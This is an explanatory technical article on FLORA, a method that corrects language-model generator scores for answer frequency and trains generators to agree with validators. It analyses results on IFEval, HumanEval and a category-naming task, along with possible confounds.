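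FLORA only compares answers to the same question, so r has to be similar across those answers but doesn't have to be 1. If r were 0.025 for every answer to a question, leaving it out would multiply all the ratios by 40 without changing their order.

Rodriguez and colleagues set r to 1, arguing that both policies reflect how common an answer is, whether or not it is correct. They concede that they can't estimate r even for fairly simple questions, and cite FLORA's results as indirect support. Those results can show that the corrected score is useful, but not that r is close to 1, since a score may improve on the raw probability even when r varies a good deal.

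### What the theorem implies for agreement

The earlier assumption about log-odds is correct in the special case where the agent is certain that a question has exactly one right answer, with one way of writing it. There is then only one option for π, so p_G equals p_V and the two sets of log-odds match. The assumption fails when several answers or wordings share the generator's probability.

The theorem describes agreement between an agent's answers and its own beliefs, which may be false. An agent that is 95% sure hydrogen is a noble gas satisfies the equation as well as one with correct beliefs. If the model fits the filtered pairs exactly, the 2023 method multiplies the validator's odds by the same ratio, p_G/p_G′. A validator that started by guessing would therefore satisfy the equation, with r = 1, after one round, without learning any chemistry.

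### Two scores for a real model

Language models aren't rational agents of this kind. Rodriguez and colleagues note that a model has no consistent set of beliefs behind its answers, and that prompts may not draw out its beliefs even if it had them. They approximate p_V by the probability of "Yes" after a validator prompt and p_G by the probability of the answer after the normal prompt. They then subtract one of two estimates of how common the answer is:

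- The negative-prompt correction follows the theorem: log P(answer | prompt for a right answer) − log P(answer | prompt for a wrong answer).
- The unconditional correction is cheaper: log P(answer | prompt for a right answer) − log P(answer), where the last term is the answer's probability without any question.

A model may handle the negative prompt badly, as happened with the requests for wrong answers in the 2023 consistency test. The unconditional correction avoids that prompt but relies on estimates of P(answer), which Holtzman and colleagues found "vary wildly" in GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they estimated the answer's probability after a generic phrase instead.

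In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that comparing two prompts helps. They measured how likely a statement was after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. They tested 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements in eight languages. The average AUROC for distinguishing true statements from false ones was 63% using only the likelihood after the factual description, 60% using only the likelihood after the non-factual one, and 69% using the difference between them. A validator-style score based on the probabilities of "True" and "False" also reached 69%. Srey and colleagues suggest that the subtraction cancels effects common to both likelihoods, such as word frequency, but they haven't shown that frequency is the cause.

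### The correction without any training

Rodriguez and colleagues first applied the corrections to untrained models on three tasks. IFEval consists of instructions with checkable conditions, such as writing a poem of at least 350 words. HumanEval consists of short Python programming problems. The third task is to name members of a category, such as furniture. The table gives the generator's AUROC in percent, followed by ρ, both averaged over prompts. The model is Google's Gemma-2-9B for IFEval and categories, and the larger Gemma-4-31B for HumanEval.

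| Generator score | IFEval | HumanEval | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 57.5 / 0.163 | 65.7 / 0.341 | 66.9 / 0.315 |
| Unconditional correction | 81.0 / 0.440 | 72.9 / 0.224 | 77.7 / 0.500 |
| Negative-prompt correction | 64.5 / 0.253 | 71.1 / 0.385 | 81.2 / 0.480 |

Both corrections raised AUROC on every task, by as much as 23.5 points on IFEval, without changing the model's weights. Much of the apparent gap between generator and validator therefore came from how the researchers scored the generator. They write that both corrections also raised ρ on all tasks, but the unconditional one lowered it on HumanEval from 0.341 to 0.224, so the generator's scores agreed less with the validator's even though they ranked programs more accurately.

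On IFEval, some of the gain may come from removing the penalty for length. A long response has a low probability both with and without the prompt, so most of that penalty cancels in the subtraction. Dividing the raw score by the number of tokens would be a useful comparison, because it corrects for length but not for how common the wording is.

### How FLORA trains the generator

Each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt. The validator's probabilities for the two answers have to differ by more than a set margin, so that training doesn't follow tiny differences. If y⁺ is the answer the validator prefers, y⁻ is the other and s is the corrected score, the loss that training reduces is

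L = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) + λ_G·L_G + λ_V·L_V,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the two λs are weights.

The first term applies to every pair and trains the generator to rank the pair as the validator does. The other two terms, L_G and L_V, need correctness labels. L_G is the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over the answers labelled correct, so reducing it makes the generator more likely to write them. L_V does the same for the correct "Yes" or "No" verdict on each labelled answer.

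In the noble gas example, the validator prefers oganesson. With raw scores, the difference between oganesson and hydrogen is log(0.016/0.08) = −1.61, and the first term is 1.79, so training would push hard to make "oganesson" a more common answer than "hydrogen". With corrected scores, the difference is log(4/0.25) = 2.77, and the term is only 0.06, which removes most of the pressure to generate "oganesson" more often.

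The terms can conflict when the validator is wrong. If it scores hydrogen above helium, the ranking term pushes hydrogen up and helium down, while L_G pushes helium up. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore keep a labelled answer as y⁺ only if it is correct, and as y⁻ only if it is incorrect. This rule also drops pairs in which both answers are correct, such as helium and oganesson.

Every fully labelled pair that remains after filtering ranks a right answer above a wrong one. An answer key alone would give the same ranking, so for these pairs the validator only helps decide which ones enter the training data. It can add a ranking of its own only when a label is missing. This makes it harder to tell what generator–validator agreement contributes than in the original method, which used no labels.

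### Results after training

Rodriguez and colleagues trained the two Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B, but only on tasks where the untrained validator's AUROC was above 65%. This ruled out Gemma-2-9B for HumanEval. They tested on new prompts or categories and compared FLORA with three other methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on the labels, without the ranking term;
- an adapted form of consistency fine-tuning, which keeps a candidate answer if its generator and validator scores are both above average or both below;
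- RankAlign, which ranks uncorrected scores, may compare answers to different prompts and uses no labels in its loss.

Each cell gives the generator's AUROC in percent, followed by ρ. All methods on a task use the same correction at test time.

| Method | IFEval, Gemma-2 | IFEval, Qwen | HumanEval, Gemma-4 | HumanEval, Qwen | Categories, Gemma-2 | Categories, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.2 / 0.355 | 69.3 / 0.215 | 72.9 / 0.224 | 65.7 / 0.304 | 81.2 / 0.480 | 73.5 / 0.429 |
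| Supervised | 74.4 / 0.295 | 73.1 / 0.241 | 84.5 / 0.285 | 94.1 / 0.563 | 88.1 / 0.640 | 82.6 / 0.486 |
| Adapted consistency | 58.7 / 0.008 | 69.8 / 0.224 | 74.9 / 0.490 | 92.6 / 0.535 | 85.3 / 0.508 | 80.1 / 0.566 |
| RankAlign | 74.9 / 0.299 | 75.4 / 0.328 | 86.9 / 0.409 | 90.2 / 0.695 | 91.6 / 0.752 | 88.2 / 0.704 |
| FLORA, unconditional | 85.1 / 0.628 | 79.6 / 0.433 | 92.2 / 0.668 | 83.2 / 0.589 | 92.5 / 0.738 | 87.3 / 0.694 |
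| FLORA, negative prompt | 60.8 / 0.344 | 66.0 / 0.447 | 94.2 / 0.763 | 88.9 / 0.685 | 92.3 / 0.722 | 88.2 / 0.694 |

If we use the better FLORA version in each column, FLORA has the highest AUROC in four settings and ties with RankAlign in a fifth. On HumanEval with Qwen, plain supervised training leads by 5.2 points. FLORA has the highest ρ in three settings, and RankAlign is ahead in the other three by at most 0.014. FLORA's lead is clearest on HumanEval with Gemma-4. Its 4.2-point lead over RankAlign on IFEval with Qwen could be chance, because the test has only 20 prompts and FLORA's score of 79.6% has a standard error of 3.4 points.

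The size of the improvement on IFEval with Gemma-2 is also uncertain. The corrected but untrained model scores 78.2% in this comparison and 81.0% in the earlier one, and Rodriguez and colleagues don't explain the difference. Training therefore added either 6.9 or 4.1 points, much less than the correction alone had added.

Choosing the wrong correction can undo the benefit of training. FLORA with the negative prompt lowered Gemma-2's AUROC on IFEval to 60.8%, well below the untrained model's. The researchers trained this version with the negative prompt but scored it, like every other method on IFEval, with the unconditional correction. That mismatch may explain some of the drop, although it did no visible harm on HumanEval with Gemma-4. A developer would need labelled test data to find out which version works on a new task.

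Adapted consistency fine-tuning did worst on IFEval with Gemma-2, where ρ fell almost to zero. Its filter may be partly responsible, because it discards rare right answers, which have below-average generator scores and above-average validator scores. But the result doesn't directly test the 2023 method, which filters by verdicts rather than average scores.

To isolate the effect of correcting for frequency during training, Rodriguez and colleagues also trained FLORA on raw generator scores and applied the correction only at test time. On IFEval with Gemma-2, correcting during training raised accuracy (AUROC) from 78.5% to 85.1% but barely changed agreement (ρ), which rose from 0.611 to 0.628. On HumanEval, it raised AUROC from 87.9% to 94.2% and ρ from 0.602 to 0.763.

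### Where the accuracy came from

AUROC measures accuracy against labels, so these gains reflect better accuracy, not only closer agreement between the generator and validator. It is less clear whether the gains came from the validator. In the category task, Gemma-2's validator started with an AUROC of 94.9%, and training raised the generator's from 81.2% to 92.5%, as one would expect if the generator learned from a stronger validator.

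The IFEval results don't fit that explanation. Before training, Gemma-2's validator had an AUROC of 78.4%, about the same as the corrected generator's, so the generator had little to gain from matching it. After training, the generator reached 85.1% and the validator only 79.4%. A generator that copied the validator's ranking exactly would have had the same AUROC as the validator, so much of the gain probably came from the labels. Training on the ranking term with labelled pairs alone, without using the validator, would show how much.

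The variable names may be a simpler explanation for the HumanEval results. To create solutions that were correct but unlikely, the researchers changed the variable names in all the correct solutions to capital letters. In their published example, the correct program uses the name HASH_OBJECT and the incorrect one uses m. A model trained on correct solutions could learn to prefer capitals and then rank new programs well without judging whether they work. This might explain how supervised training raised Qwen's generator from 65.7% to 94.1%, while the same model's validator reached only 86.5%. Using capitals in the incorrect solutions too would remove this difference.

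### Effect on the validator

Training that ranks answers can also leave the validator worse at its job. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Untrained | Supervised | FLORA, unconditional | FLORA, negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| IFEval, Qwen | 70.8 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4 | 71.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 65.3 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
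| Categories, Gemma-2 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| Categories, Qwen | 87.9 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |

FLORA improved the validator on IFEval and HumanEval. On the category task, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. On HumanEval, Gemma-4's accuracy rose by up to 16.9 points, while its AUROC rose only from 90.8% to 94.0%. The validator already ranked most programs correctly, so training seems mainly to have shifted its threshold for outputting "Yes".

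Training on the labelled verdicts probably keeps the validator from getting worse. RankAlign, which doesn't train on them, lowered the AUROC of Gemma-2's validator on IFEval from 78.4% to 70.5%.

### Ranking answers and giving them

All these tests use fixed sets of candidate answers, many of which came from other models. GPT-4o mini wrote the IFEval responses, twelve different models wrote the programs, and GPT-5 supplied incorrect category members. Using fixed sets lets the researchers test correct answers that a model would rarely write itself, but good results on these sets may not carry over to the model's own mistakes.

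Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that a model gives better answers when it takes the most likely token at each step. Better ranking doesn't guarantee better answers. In the noble gas example, if the chance of "oganesson" after a request for a wrong answer halves from 0.4% to 0.2%, its ratio doubles from 4 to 8. Its corrected score rises, but the model still writes it in only 1.6% of replies to the normal question. If training changes the subtracted probability in this way, AUROC can improve while users see the same answers.

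A developer could sample several answers and use the corrected score to choose among them. The ratio would be a risky guide to choosing among all possible strings, because even a bizarre string has a ratio of 1,000 if its probability is one in a billion after the normal prompt and one in a trillion after the negative prompt. A direct test would have the model answer new questions before and after FLORA training, and use an answer key to check both its most likely answer and the sampled answer with the highest corrected score.
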